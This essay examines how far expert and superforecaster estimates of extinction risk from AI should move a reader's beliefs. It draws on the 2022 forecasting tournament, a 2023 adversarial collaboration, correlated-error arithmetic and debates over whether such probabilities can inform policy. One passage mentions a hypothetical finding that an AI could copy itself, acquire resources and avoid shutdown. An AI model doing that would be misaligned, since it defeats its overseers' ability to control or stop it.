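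Berger writes that he was at first sceptical that AI risk was as important as his colleagues at the organisation thought, but that several years of faster progress than he expected have made him take it more seriously. Anyone can check the pace of progress. But he was also working every day among people who already took the risk seriously, and we can't tell from his account how much each influence contributed.

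Funders may affect what people say more than what they think. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant after reading public statements by the recipient that it called "objectionable" and "contrary to the values of SFF". It did not cite his estimate of the risk as a reason. Still, other applicants will have noticed that funders read what they write, and those with awkward opinions of any kind may keep them quiet.

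A fellowship could directly test whether training, jobs and grants change people's opinions of AI risk. MATS rejects more than nine in ten applicants, some of whom must be nearly as good as those it accepts. If it asked all applicants to estimate the risk, then asked again two years later, the difference between the narrowly accepted and the narrowly rejected would show the effect. If the two groups' estimates stayed close, that would mean the field attracts people who are already worried rather than making them worried.

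### The unconcerned have ties too

Researchers who dismiss the risk also share teachers, employers and funders with one another. Training in machine learning rewards measurable results and teaches people to distrust long chains of reasoning about systems nobody has built. This distrust prevents many mistakes, but it would also lead thousands of well-trained people to overlook the same danger if AI is dangerous in a way that no experiment can yet show.

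The commercial incentives are also larger on this side. Berger says some of the people he tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year working on safety at big AI companies. A company that pays its safety staff that much presumably expects to make a lot of money from AI, which a slowdown would put at risk. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and people who stay at such companies may keep similar worries to themselves. Others may come to believe what suits them, and the sincerity of their confidence would not make it better evidence.

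Some of the money for safety research comes from funders that have invested in AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation, second in Manifund's table for 2026, owns a large stake in OpenAI. It stands to gain more if people believe research can solve AI's dangers than if they believe the dangers call for a halt. Coefficient Giving says that when it and Good Ventures invest in AI companies, by default they donate the shares to a malaria charity. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, yet his priorities as a donor include speed limits and off-switches for AI. People who fund restrictions on their own investments are probably sincere, though they may still be mistaken.

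Ethics researchers who think that warnings of extinction are a distraction form a community too, with its own conferences and a shared background in social criticism of technology. If 68.2% of their collaborations with authors in either camp are with each other, a hundred of them don't provide a hundred independent objections. The same is true of safety researchers and their warnings.

Discounting only one side for its shared background can lead to absurd conclusions. Suppose 300 safety researchers call the risk serious and 100 ethics researchers call it overstated. Errors have a correlation of 0.1 within each community and none between them. The 300 then count as 9.7 independent judges and the 100 as 9.2. If each independent judge who calls the risk serious multiplies the odds of serious risk by 1.5, and each who calls it overstated divides them by 1.5, all 400 opinions together multiply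 the odds by only about 1.2. A reader who discounted only the safety researchers would set 9.7 judges against 100 and divide the odds by several million billion.

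## The superforecasters who give lower estimates

Superforecasters are people who made unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, mostly on questions settled within a year or two, such as who will win a foreign election. Most don't specialise in AI. They are a useful comparison with signatories and survey respondents because they were chosen for their accuracy rather than their interest in AI. They also give much lower estimates. In a 2022 tournament, their median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction before 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for AI specialists.

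### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock runs with Ezra Karger and Josh Rosenberg, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to a summary Bridget Williams wrote with the institute, 169 people took part, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats.

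In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first made forecasts privately, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other, and finally showed each team the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout, and they wrote more than five million words of explanation.

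Forecasts made in 2022 about 2100 can't be checked in time to reward forecasters for accuracy. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) gives slow feedback as one reason why ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly. The organisers of the 2022 tournament instead paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what others would say.

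| Event before 2100 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Nuclear war causes human extinction | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| A natural event, such as an asteroid impact, causes human extinction | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Anything causes human extinction | 1% | 6% |

The experts in the AI and nuclear rows are specialists in those subjects. Superforecasters and experts agreed almost exactly on natural disasters, where the geological record shows how often such disasters happen, so superforecasters don't simply give lower numbers for everything.

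The nuclear row is a reason not to read too much into the AI row. Nuclear specialists put the risk of extinction from their subject about seven times as high as superforecasters did, and AI specialists put the risk from AI about eight times as high. Perhaps specialists in both fields know something that outsiders don't, or perhaps worried people choose to study dangerous things. Either way, a reader who had seen only the nuclear result could have guessed that AI specialists would be several times more worried than superforecasters, so the reader learns little about AI in particular from the AI result. The comparison is rough, because the tournament had only about ten nuclear experts.

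General temperament also seems to matter. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons. The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. This might be because they understood the debate better, or because they were mostly superforecasters, who have more practice at this sort of task.

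Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other in four months of argument. The AI specialists' median forecast for extinction fell from 6% in the private first stage to 3% at the end, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the specialists' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve. Karger gives even this change little weight, since news about AI may have caused it.

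Karger recalls that some experts based their forecasts on the estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and that superforecasters replied that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence. The superforecasters had a point about borrowed estimates, but Ord also gives reasons for his, and dismissing the estimates doesn't answer those reasons.

The format may have made persuasion harder. Participants argued in written threads with mostly anonymous teammates, and one recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the question. Readers of the announcement, citing the full report, pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. They added that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The expert medians therefore come from people who were unusually willing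 to spend months debating existential risk, many of whom had links to a movement that worries about it.

### Eight weeks of closer argument

In *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander looked for reasons to doubt the results. His own estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was 33%. He suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a few months of discussing them alongside a dozen other topics wasn't enough to absorb them.

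By then Rosenberg and colleagues had tested this idea in an adversarial collaboration between eleven sceptics and eleven concerned people, which they ran in April and May 2023 and reported in 2024. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The organisers chose sceptics who had put the risk below 1% in the tournament, and concerned people whom they expected to put it above 10%. The size of the gap between the groups therefore comes from this selection, and the interesting result is that the gap changed little during the study.

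The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the concerned group. The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history, and could question specialists from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, where they summarised each other's views and looked for events that would change their minds.

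| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that left fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy for a million years. After eight weeks, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower estimate than the least worried member of the concerned group. Six of the concerned people lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public responded after the release of GPT-4, rather than because of anything the sceptics had told them.

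Misunderstanding probably isn't the main cause of the disagreement. In a final survey, each side could state the other's best arguments much as the other side would have put them. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that a deeper kind of understanding may take longer to reach. Karger replies that nothing in the results suggests the groups would have agreed after 1,000 hours.

The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best they found was a report by METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or by a similar body, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected that learning whether this had happened would narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2. Karger says the sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance, but that it would raise their estimate of the risk from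 0.1% to 1%.

Someone whose estimate is so low can expect only small changes to it. A person who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there's more than a 10% chance of finding evidence that would raise their estimate to 1%, because the average of their possible future estimates must equal the present one. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is the kind of real demonstration that the sceptics said would move them more than theory, though it isn't the same as an AI copying itself and evading shutdown.

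The groups' forecasts were closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about several bad outcomes over the next thousand years: AI causing extinction, a halving of the human population, or average well-being below 4 out of 10. The concerned group's median probability was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Both groups also thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, with medians of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

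This agreement supports less than it seems to, because the 30% includes outcomes in which everyone is alive but miserable. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3 percentage points of it would fall before 2100. They put the chance of an existential catastrophe by then at 0.12%, so most of the 30% must be for outcomes that are milder than an existential catastrophe or that happen after 2100.

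Several sceptics objected to the label. One said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond the same way whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%. The sceptics' median estimate for a loss of that size by 2100 was 1%, and the concerned group's was 32%.

The remaining disagreement seems to have come from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Either starting point could have led the people who shared it into the same error.

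### Which group forecast AI better

The tournament included short-range questions so that the organisers could compare the groups' accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on the 38 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. Four of them concerned AI progress, and the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

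| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts were closer. The Olympiad gold medal came in 2025, while the experts' median forecast was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035.

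How much this should raise a reader's trust in the experts depends on whether the four results are separate evidence. If they are, multiplying the four ratios of the experts' probability to the superforecasters' gives a likelihood ratio of about 65 in the experts' favour. But all four came about largely because language models improved faster than people expected. If they count as one surprise, the ratio is only about 2.8, the typical ratio for a single question.

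The climate questions suggest another reason for caution, because experts expected technology to advance faster than superforecasters did on both climate and AI. This made the experts more accurate about AI, where progress was fast, but less accurate about clean energy, where it was slow. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

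Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be chance. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, so combining forecasts helped, as it should when forecasters don't share all their errors.

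The institute also found no relationship between participants' accuracy and how worried they were about long-term risks. This weakens the argument for deferring to superforecasters because of their record, and equally the argument for deferring to AI specialists because of their better AI forecasts. Karger had expected this result, because when he compared the participants most worried about AI with the least worried, their short-range forecasts hardly differed.

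The superforecasters' estimate depends partly on how fast AI progresses. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that they would have more than quadrupled their extinction estimate, to over 1.5%, if they had known that human-level or economically transformative AI would arrive by 2070. In 2022 their median date for an advanced AI system was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. The institute has since asked a new panel about artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median date, if such AI arrives this century, is 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts.

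The definitions differ, so the dates can't show exactly how far opinion moved. But in 2026 the superforecasters expected general AI slightly sooner than the experts did, so expecting slower progress can no longer explain why they would be less worried. A superforecaster who still accepted the 2022 group's conditional estimate, and now thought there was an even chance of such AI by 2070, would have to estimate the extinction risk at 0.76% or more. That is twice the tournament median, and reaching it requires no new argument about whether AI is dangerous.

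### Whom to trust more

The case for trusting superforecasters rests on their record, but that record comes from questions about the much nearer future. Rosenberg and colleagues mention a forecasting competition in which the average question stayed open for 214 days. A forecast made in 2022 about 2100 looks about 130 times as far ahead. They also cite research by Tetlock and others on slow-moving political trends, in which experts forecasting 25 years ahead were more accurate than simple extrapolation, though much less accurate than when forecasting two years ahead.

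No one has shown that superforecasters are good at estimating very small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a series of unlikely events a 0.38% chance, and another gives each a 3% chance. If none of the events happens, the record favours the first forecaster, but it would take about 112 independent events to favour the lower estimates by 20 to 1. Questions about extinction can't supply such a series, so any test has to use other rare events and assume that the skill carries over.

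The tournament's survey of the public shows how much framing can change estimates of small probabilities. The framing effect described earlier lowered the public's median for AI extinction from 2%, which was between the superforecasters' and experts' medians, to one in 30 million. When Karger's team removed the rarest events from the examples it showed people, several chose the lowest number that remained. As of 2024 the institute hadn't tested the framing effect on superforecasters or experts. Superforecasters are more used to probabilities and would probably be less easily swayed, but nobody knows by how much.

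Superforecasters are also less independent than 89 unconnected people would be. They did well in the same kind of contest, they organise their work through a common forum, and many begin by asking how often similar things have happened before. That habit works well in ordinary times, but it could mislead everyone who relies on it when a technology has no close precedent.

Selection affects both groups. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks, so those who did take part may be more worried than superforecasters in general. Karger also thinks some of the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part. Not all skilled forecasters give low estimates. Several of the concerned participants in the 2023 study had strong public records on short-range questions, and a commenter on the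 tournament's announcement named a few other successful forecasters who put the risk higher than the typical superforecaster does.

The effective-number formula can be used to compare the groups, although the correlations are again assumptions. Suppose 30 of the 80 experts were AI specialists, and that errors within each group have a correlation of 0.3. The 89 superforecasters are then equivalent to 3.2 independent judges and the 30 specialists to 3.1, so the larger group has almost no advantage. If the correlation between a specialist's error and a superforecaster's is only 0.05, the average of the two group averages is equivalent to about 5.5 independent judges. Adding another 30 specialists instead would raise the specialists' number only from 3.1 to 3.2. Superforecasters are worth consulting mainly because their mistakes are likely to differ from the specialists' mistakes.

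The disagreement is also direct evidence of shared error within a group, which one group's answers alone can't provide. The specialists' odds of extinction are about eight times the superforecasters', so whatever the true figure is, at least one group's median must be wrong by a factor of 2.8 (the square root of eight) or more. Individual mistakes mostly cancel out in groups of this size, so an error this large probably comes from something the group's members have in common.

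Neither group's record is strong enough to justify ignoring the other. The specialists have some advantage in forecasting the pace of AI progress and probably know more about how the systems work, while the superforecasters are less likely to have chosen the subject out of fear. Giving the groups equal weight is a reasonable starting point, and a reader who trusts one group more could give it three-quarters of the weight.

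### Combining 0.38% and 3%

The simple average of the two medians is 1.7%. This is the right answer for someone who thinks one of the groups has the correct number and each is equally likely to be that group. The average depends mostly on the higher estimate. If the superforecasters' median had been one in a million instead of 0.38%, the average would still have been 1.5%.

The geometric mean of the odds gives a lower figure. The superforecasters' odds are about 0.0038 to 1 and the specialists' about 0.031 to 1, and the square root of their product is 0.011 to 1, or 1.1%. This method treats each group's odds as the true odds multiplied by some error, and assumes that a group is as likely to be eight times too high as eight times too low. Very low estimates have much more influence with this method. If the superforecasters had said one in a million, the result would have been about 0.02%.

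| Weight on the specialists | Average of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 75% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

Both methods always give an answer between the two groups' estimates, which makes sense if the groups have much the same information and interpret it differently. If their information were independent, the answer could lie outside that range. For example, if both groups had started from a prior of 0.1% and learned entirely different things, both would have found evidence for the risk, and a reader who combined that evidence should estimate about 10%. Full independence is unrealistic because the groups spent months reading each other's arguments, but some of what the specialists know probably never reached the superforecasters.

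The medians also hide the most extreme opinions. In the 2023 study the sceptics' final mean was 0.46%, almost four times their median, because a few of them gave much higher figures. Pooling means instead of medians would usually give a higher estimate from the same people.

Karger warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups, since both might be too high or both too low. He suggests trying each group's figure in the decision at hand to see whether the answer changes. The economist Matt Clancy did this in a study of whether scientific research does more good than harm after accounting for the danger of new technologies, and some of his conclusions depended on whose forecasts he used. For a decision like that, a pooled figure of 1.1% or 1.7% would hide the disagreement that matters most.

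## How many independent sources there are and how far they should move a probability

Nobody has measured how strongly AI researchers' errors are correlated, so any estimate of the effective number of independent sources among people who warn of extinction depends on guesses. Calculating one still shows which guesses matter most. Suppose 350 people, about as many as signed the Center for AI Safety's statement at launch, all say that the risk isn't negligible.

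### Seven groups of fifty

Suppose also that the signatories belong to seven groups of 50, such as the staffs of three AI companies, the independent safety organisations, and academics from three countries. The effective number of independent sources then depends on how strongly errors correlate within groups and between them.

| Assumption | Correlation inside groups | Correlation between groups | Effective number |
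|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with nothing in common | 0.4 | 0 | 17.0 |
| Groups with a little in common | 0.4 | 0.1 | 6.9 |
| Groups with a lot in common | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.9 |

In the second row, for example, the formula for groups gives 350/(1 + 49 × 0.4 + 300 × 0.1), or 350/50.6.

A correlation of 0.4 to 0.6 between colleagues is plausible because they see the same internal results, and safety teams hire people who are already worried. Diebold and colleagues found correlations of about 0.6 for inflation and 0.8 for growth among professional economists, even though they work for many different institutions. The main reason to assume a lower correlation for AI researchers is that they disagree so widely.

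Experts' judgments are often positively correlated in other fields too. Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, examined every study in a TU Delft database. He found correlations between different experts' judgments more often than between one expert's judgments on different questions. When experts' judgments were correlated, methods that accounted for this produced better forecasts. Wilson and Farrow (2018), in *Combining Judgements from Correlated Experts*, suggest shared biases, backgrounds and experience as possible causes of the correlations in 45 studies.

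The correlation between groups is harder to choose, but it can't credibly be zero. Company staff, safety organisations and academics share some sources of error, because a handful of writers developed the main argument and one foundation supplies most of the safety money. Seventeen, which assumes zero correlation, is therefore an upper limit rather than an estimate.

The spread of researchers' answers helps show what correlations of 0.1 and 0.3 mean. In the 2023 survey the standard deviation was 23 percentage points. With that much private disagreement, a correlation of 0.1 corresponds to a typical shared error of about 8 points, and 0.3 to one of about 15. The mean answer was 16.2%, so a shared error of 15 points would be about right if the true risk were 1%, as the most sceptical forecasters think, but far too large if it were near 10%. Choosing between 0.1 and 0.3 therefore already involves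 some opinion about how high the true risk is.

Sometimes the shared source is easy to find. A commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* remembered more than a dozen people saying in 2018 that AI was about to pass some threshold. When asked why, they said smart people they trusted thought so. The commenter talked to a couple of those trusted people, who had heard it from others and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. About a year later, Hassabis turned out to be right. The dozen opinions together provided about as much evidence as his alone, which in this case was a lot.

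The correlation between groups affects the effective number most, because each signatory shares a group with only 49 others, while 300 are in other groups. Starting from the middle row, raising the correlation within groups from 0.4 to 0.6 lowers the effective number from 6.9 to 5.8, while raising the correlation between groups from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers it to 3.2. The number of groups matters less. The signatories would count as 5.7 independent judges if they were in four equal groups, like the four companies that supplied nearly all the names on "Pacing the Frontier", and as 9.1 if they were in 35 groups of ten.

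### From sources to confidence

Suppose a reader starts with a prior of 10% that the risk is more than negligible, and each independent source has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the ratio for a judge who is right 60% of the time. Three sources multiply the odds by 1.5³, or about 3.4, and raise the reader's confidence to 27%. Seven multiply them by 17 and raise it to 65%, and seventeen multiply them by 985 and raise it to 99%.

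These figures leave out the possibility of one mistake common to all seven groups. Let b be the probability that, if the risk is negligible, such a mistake makes the experts behave exactly as they would if it were real. If L is the likelihood ratio without the mistake, the ratio becomes

1/(b + (1 − b)/L)

which can't exceed the ceiling of 1/b. With seven sources and b = 0.2, it is 1/(0.2 + 0.8/17.1), or about 4.1. The table shows the reader's final confidence.

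| Shared-error probability b | 3 sources | 7 sources | 17 sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 65% | 99% |
| 0.05 | 25% | 51% | 69% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 31% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 17% | 18% |

When b is 0.2, adding more sources has little effect. Going from seven sources to seventeen adds five percentage points, and an unlimited number would add almost nothing more. Halving b to 0.1 while keeping seven sources adds eleven points, which raises the reader's probability to 42%. A reader deciding what to investigate next should therefore focus more on how easily the whole field could have fallen for a bad argument than on how many people signed.

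The result also depends on the likelihood ratio and the prior. With seven sources and b = 0.2, a likelihood ratio of 1.2 per source instead of 1.5 gives 21%, and a ratio of 2 gives 35%. With the ratio at 1.5, a reader with a prior of 1% ends at 4%, and one with a prior of 50% ends at 80%. These percentages measure confidence that the risk is too large to ignore, not the probability of extinction. Someone could be 80% confident that the risk is too large to ignore while putting the chance of extinction at 2%.

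### How dissent lowers the result

A list of signatories contains only people who agree. If some of the seven independent sources think the risk is negligible, and judges are as accurate on true claims as on false ones, each dissenting source cancels the evidence from one worried source.

| Worried sources | Dissenting sources | Confidence if b = 0 | Confidence if b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 65% | 31% |
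| 6 | 1 | 46% | 27% |
| 5 | 2 | 27% | 20% |
| 4 | 3 | 14% | 13% |

Seven sources with two dissenters provide as much evidence as three unanimous sources. Dissent is hard to measure from a survey, though, because it depends on the question. In Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If seven independent sources split in that proportion, the reader's confidence rises from 10% to 34%, or to 23% with b = 0.2. But 43% of the same people agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. If we count that 43% as dissenters and everyone else as worried, confidence rises only to 14%, or 13% with b = 0.2. Neither statement is exactly about whether the risk is negligible, and a person can reasonably agree with both.

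Experts could also share a mistake that leads them to underestimate the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and specialists both underestimated progress on AI tests, so groups that disagree about extinction can still make the same mistake. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that experts would behave as if the risk were negligible when it is real, and a 0.2 chance that they would behave as if it were real when it is negligible. Seven worried sources would then raise a prior of 10% to 27%, instead of the 31% they would reach if only the second mistake were possible. If every expert dismissed the risk, their agreement could divide the odds by at most four, which would lower the 10% prior only to 2.7%.

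We can't be sure which way selection biases surveys of AI researchers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. These researchers might play down the dangers, but they might also take them more seriously, since people who doubt that AI will ever be powerful have little reason to fear it.

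### One more signatory or one new group

In the middle case of the first table, adding a 351st signatory to one of the seven groups raises the effective number of independent sources from 6.9170 to 6.9171. Adding one person whose errors are independent of everyone else's would raise it by 1, several thousand times as much.

Diebold and colleagues derive a general version of this result. Whatever the correlation, adding a forecaster typical of the group to an average of k others reduces the mean squared error by 2/(k(k + 1)) times as much as adding the second forecaster did. The eleventh forecaster's reduction is 1.8% of the second's, and the 351st's is about 1/61,000 of it.

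Adding a new group of 50 helps more, but how much more depends on how independent it is of the existing groups. If its correlation with them is 0.1, the same as their correlation with one another, the effective number of independent sources rises from 6.9 to 7.2. If its errors are unrelated to theirs and each group is properly weighted, the number rises to 9.3.

The new group is most valuable because it may not share the others' mistake. With b = 0.2, the original signatories bring the reader's confidence to 31%. If the new group would be misled by the same bad argument, its agreement raises that confidence only to 34%. If it has a separate 0.2 chance of a shared mistake, confidence rises to 47%, because the two groups would have to be wrong for different reasons. Adding people to the original groups could never raise confidence above 36%.

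No group is completely independent, but superforecasters come closer than most. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction this century is 0.38%, or about 1 in 260. That is much lower than the figures worried researchers give, but higher than an engineer would ever accept for a bridge, so whether it counts as agreement depends on what risk the reader considers negligible.

### Are such numbers too unreliable for policy?

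Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, would object that every input to these calculations is a guess. They accept three ways for a forecaster to justify a probability to a sceptic. He can point to similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents. He can use a reliable theory, as scientists do when they extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to rare large ones. Otherwise he can only ask people to trust his judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor think the first two are unavailable for AI, because nothing like it has happened before and no theory predicts whether we would lose control.

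They use the 2022 tournament to illustrate what is left. A quarter of AI specialists put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters gave answers too close to zero to see on the graph. Those two points differ by a factor of at least 100, even after participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The two writers argue that pooling the answers may not help, because most forecasters may share the same biases, which is the problem b represents.

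Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster could exaggerate every tiny risk without anyone noticing from their track record. They compare a forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event with one who also knows it but never says less than 1%. They estimate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which is better, using the logarithmic score, a rule that punishes confident mistakes heavily.

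That figure depends on the imagined test, in which the two forecasters predict different events and only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%. Almost all the evidence is therefore irrelevant. If both forecast the same events, and the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1%, between 1,000 and 2,000 events would be enough. That is still a lot of rare events to collect, and success with them might not carry over to AI, but the exaggeration is detectable in principle.

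Narayanan and Kapoor also list reasons why estimates of AI risk might be too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and stating a high p(doom) can show loyalty to the safety community. Scoring rules with an unlimited penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens encourage forecasters to err upwards. Later forecasters also anchor on published medians. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think people who want to restrict AI must justify their numbers. This may be a fair rule for a debate about legislation, but a reader who only wants to know what is true has to consider errors in both directions.

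Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers, and that words such as "negligible" mean different things to different readers. She worked at the forecasting site Metaculus when she wrote this. Her best example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus forecasters gave it a 34% chance in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, which showed opinion changing in a way that the newspapers' contradictory predictions didn't. The invasion came on 24 February.

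Stating probabilities as numbers also helps people catch mistakes that would be hard to notice in words, including one of Hickman's. She imagines someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to a huge AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. She suggests this person might raise the estimate to one in a thousand after such an attack. But a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000 today, ten times the person's estimate.

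Still, the Ukraine question was about events in the following year, so forecasters soon learned whether they were right. Hickman suggests that people who are consistently surprised by AI progress deserve less trust about AI. That is sensible for predictions of AI progress, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no relationship between accuracy on short-range questions and estimates of long-range risks. Precise numbers aren't always clearer either. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by presenting her 15% estimate as optimistic.

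Katja Grace, defending her surveys for AI Impacts, makes a more limited claim, that even rough guesses refute the belief that nobody in AI is worried. This claim survives all these objections because it is about what researchers think, so it doesn't depend on ρ or b. Even if two thousand researchers all made the same mistake, they would still be worried. Refuting that belief removes one reason for complacency, but doesn't show how much more worried the reader should be.

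Grace adds that a government can't avoid guessing the size of the harms and benefits when it decides whether to rush a technology or regulate it. She thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guesses of whoever makes the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor say that policymakers should ignore surveys that only collect researchers' numbers and report the aggregate. If the effective number of independent judges among thousands of researchers is three, a minister who consults the survey does better than one who relies on a hunch, but by less than one would expect from the sample size.

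The two sides are closer on what governments should do. Grace would rather see urgent analysis of the dangers than action based on the exact figures. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that make sense across a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. They think restricting AI development fails this test and would probably increase the risk. A reader of their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that policies should also do well if the risk is high.

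Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a government couldn't use the table's 31% to justify closing a laboratory, because anyone affected could choose a different b. The table's comparisons depend less on b than its percentages do. If b is at least 0.05, no number of further signatures can raise a 10% prior above 69%, and if b is at least 0.2, the limit is 36%.

### Judging the arguments oneself

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if they predicted an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, anyone would ask for their evidence before believing them. Some readers conclude that they should ignore the experts' numbers and judge the arguments themselves.

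This has merit, since the arguments are public and b depends largely on how good they are. Suppose a reader with b = 0.2 and seven sources has a confidence of 31%. If he examines the main argument and finds a serious flaw that its supporters seem to have missed, he might raise b to 0.5, which lowers his confidence to 17%. If he searches hard and every objection he finds has a good answer, he might lower b to 0.1, which raises his confidence to 42%. Either change is bigger than any number of extra signatures could produce.

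But the reader is usually a less competent judge than the experts, and an argument that misleads them may also mislead the reader. After the Harvard event on AI risk, 60% of the people who had known little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives this pattern a likelihood ratio of 512 to 1. That is two to the ninth power, the ratio that would result if nine people had moved and the alternative explanation were that each had moved up or down at random, with equal probability.

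The ratio is strong evidence that the event changed minds. It isn't evidence that the risk is real, because an eloquent case for a false claim might have had the same effect. Participants also became more confident on average, including those whose estimates hadn't changed. Someone who leaves a talk feeling that he has thought the matter through may have been persuaded by the same argument as everyone else in the room.

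The experts in Field's survey, by contrast, barely changed their opinions after reading a short text, whichever text they got. They may already have known the arguments, or, as Field suggests, people may resist revising their views. The Harvard event had no control group, so we can't say how much of the difference comes from the audience and how much from the format.

A reader who is convinced by the argument after studying it should avoid counting it twice. Experts who accepted it for the same reasons mainly provide a check on his reasoning. They add more when they know things he can't find in the argument, such as how often AI systems behave unexpectedly in tests or how well current safety methods work. It makes sense for him to ask experts about those facts and to examine for himself the steps that lead from them to extinction.

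### How to measure the correlation and the shared error

Researchers could estimate ρ from questions that resolve within a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute knows the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament and expects the next batch in 2030. Diebold and colleagues' formula for ρ needs only each person's error on each question, though errors in different units would first have to be converted to a common scale.

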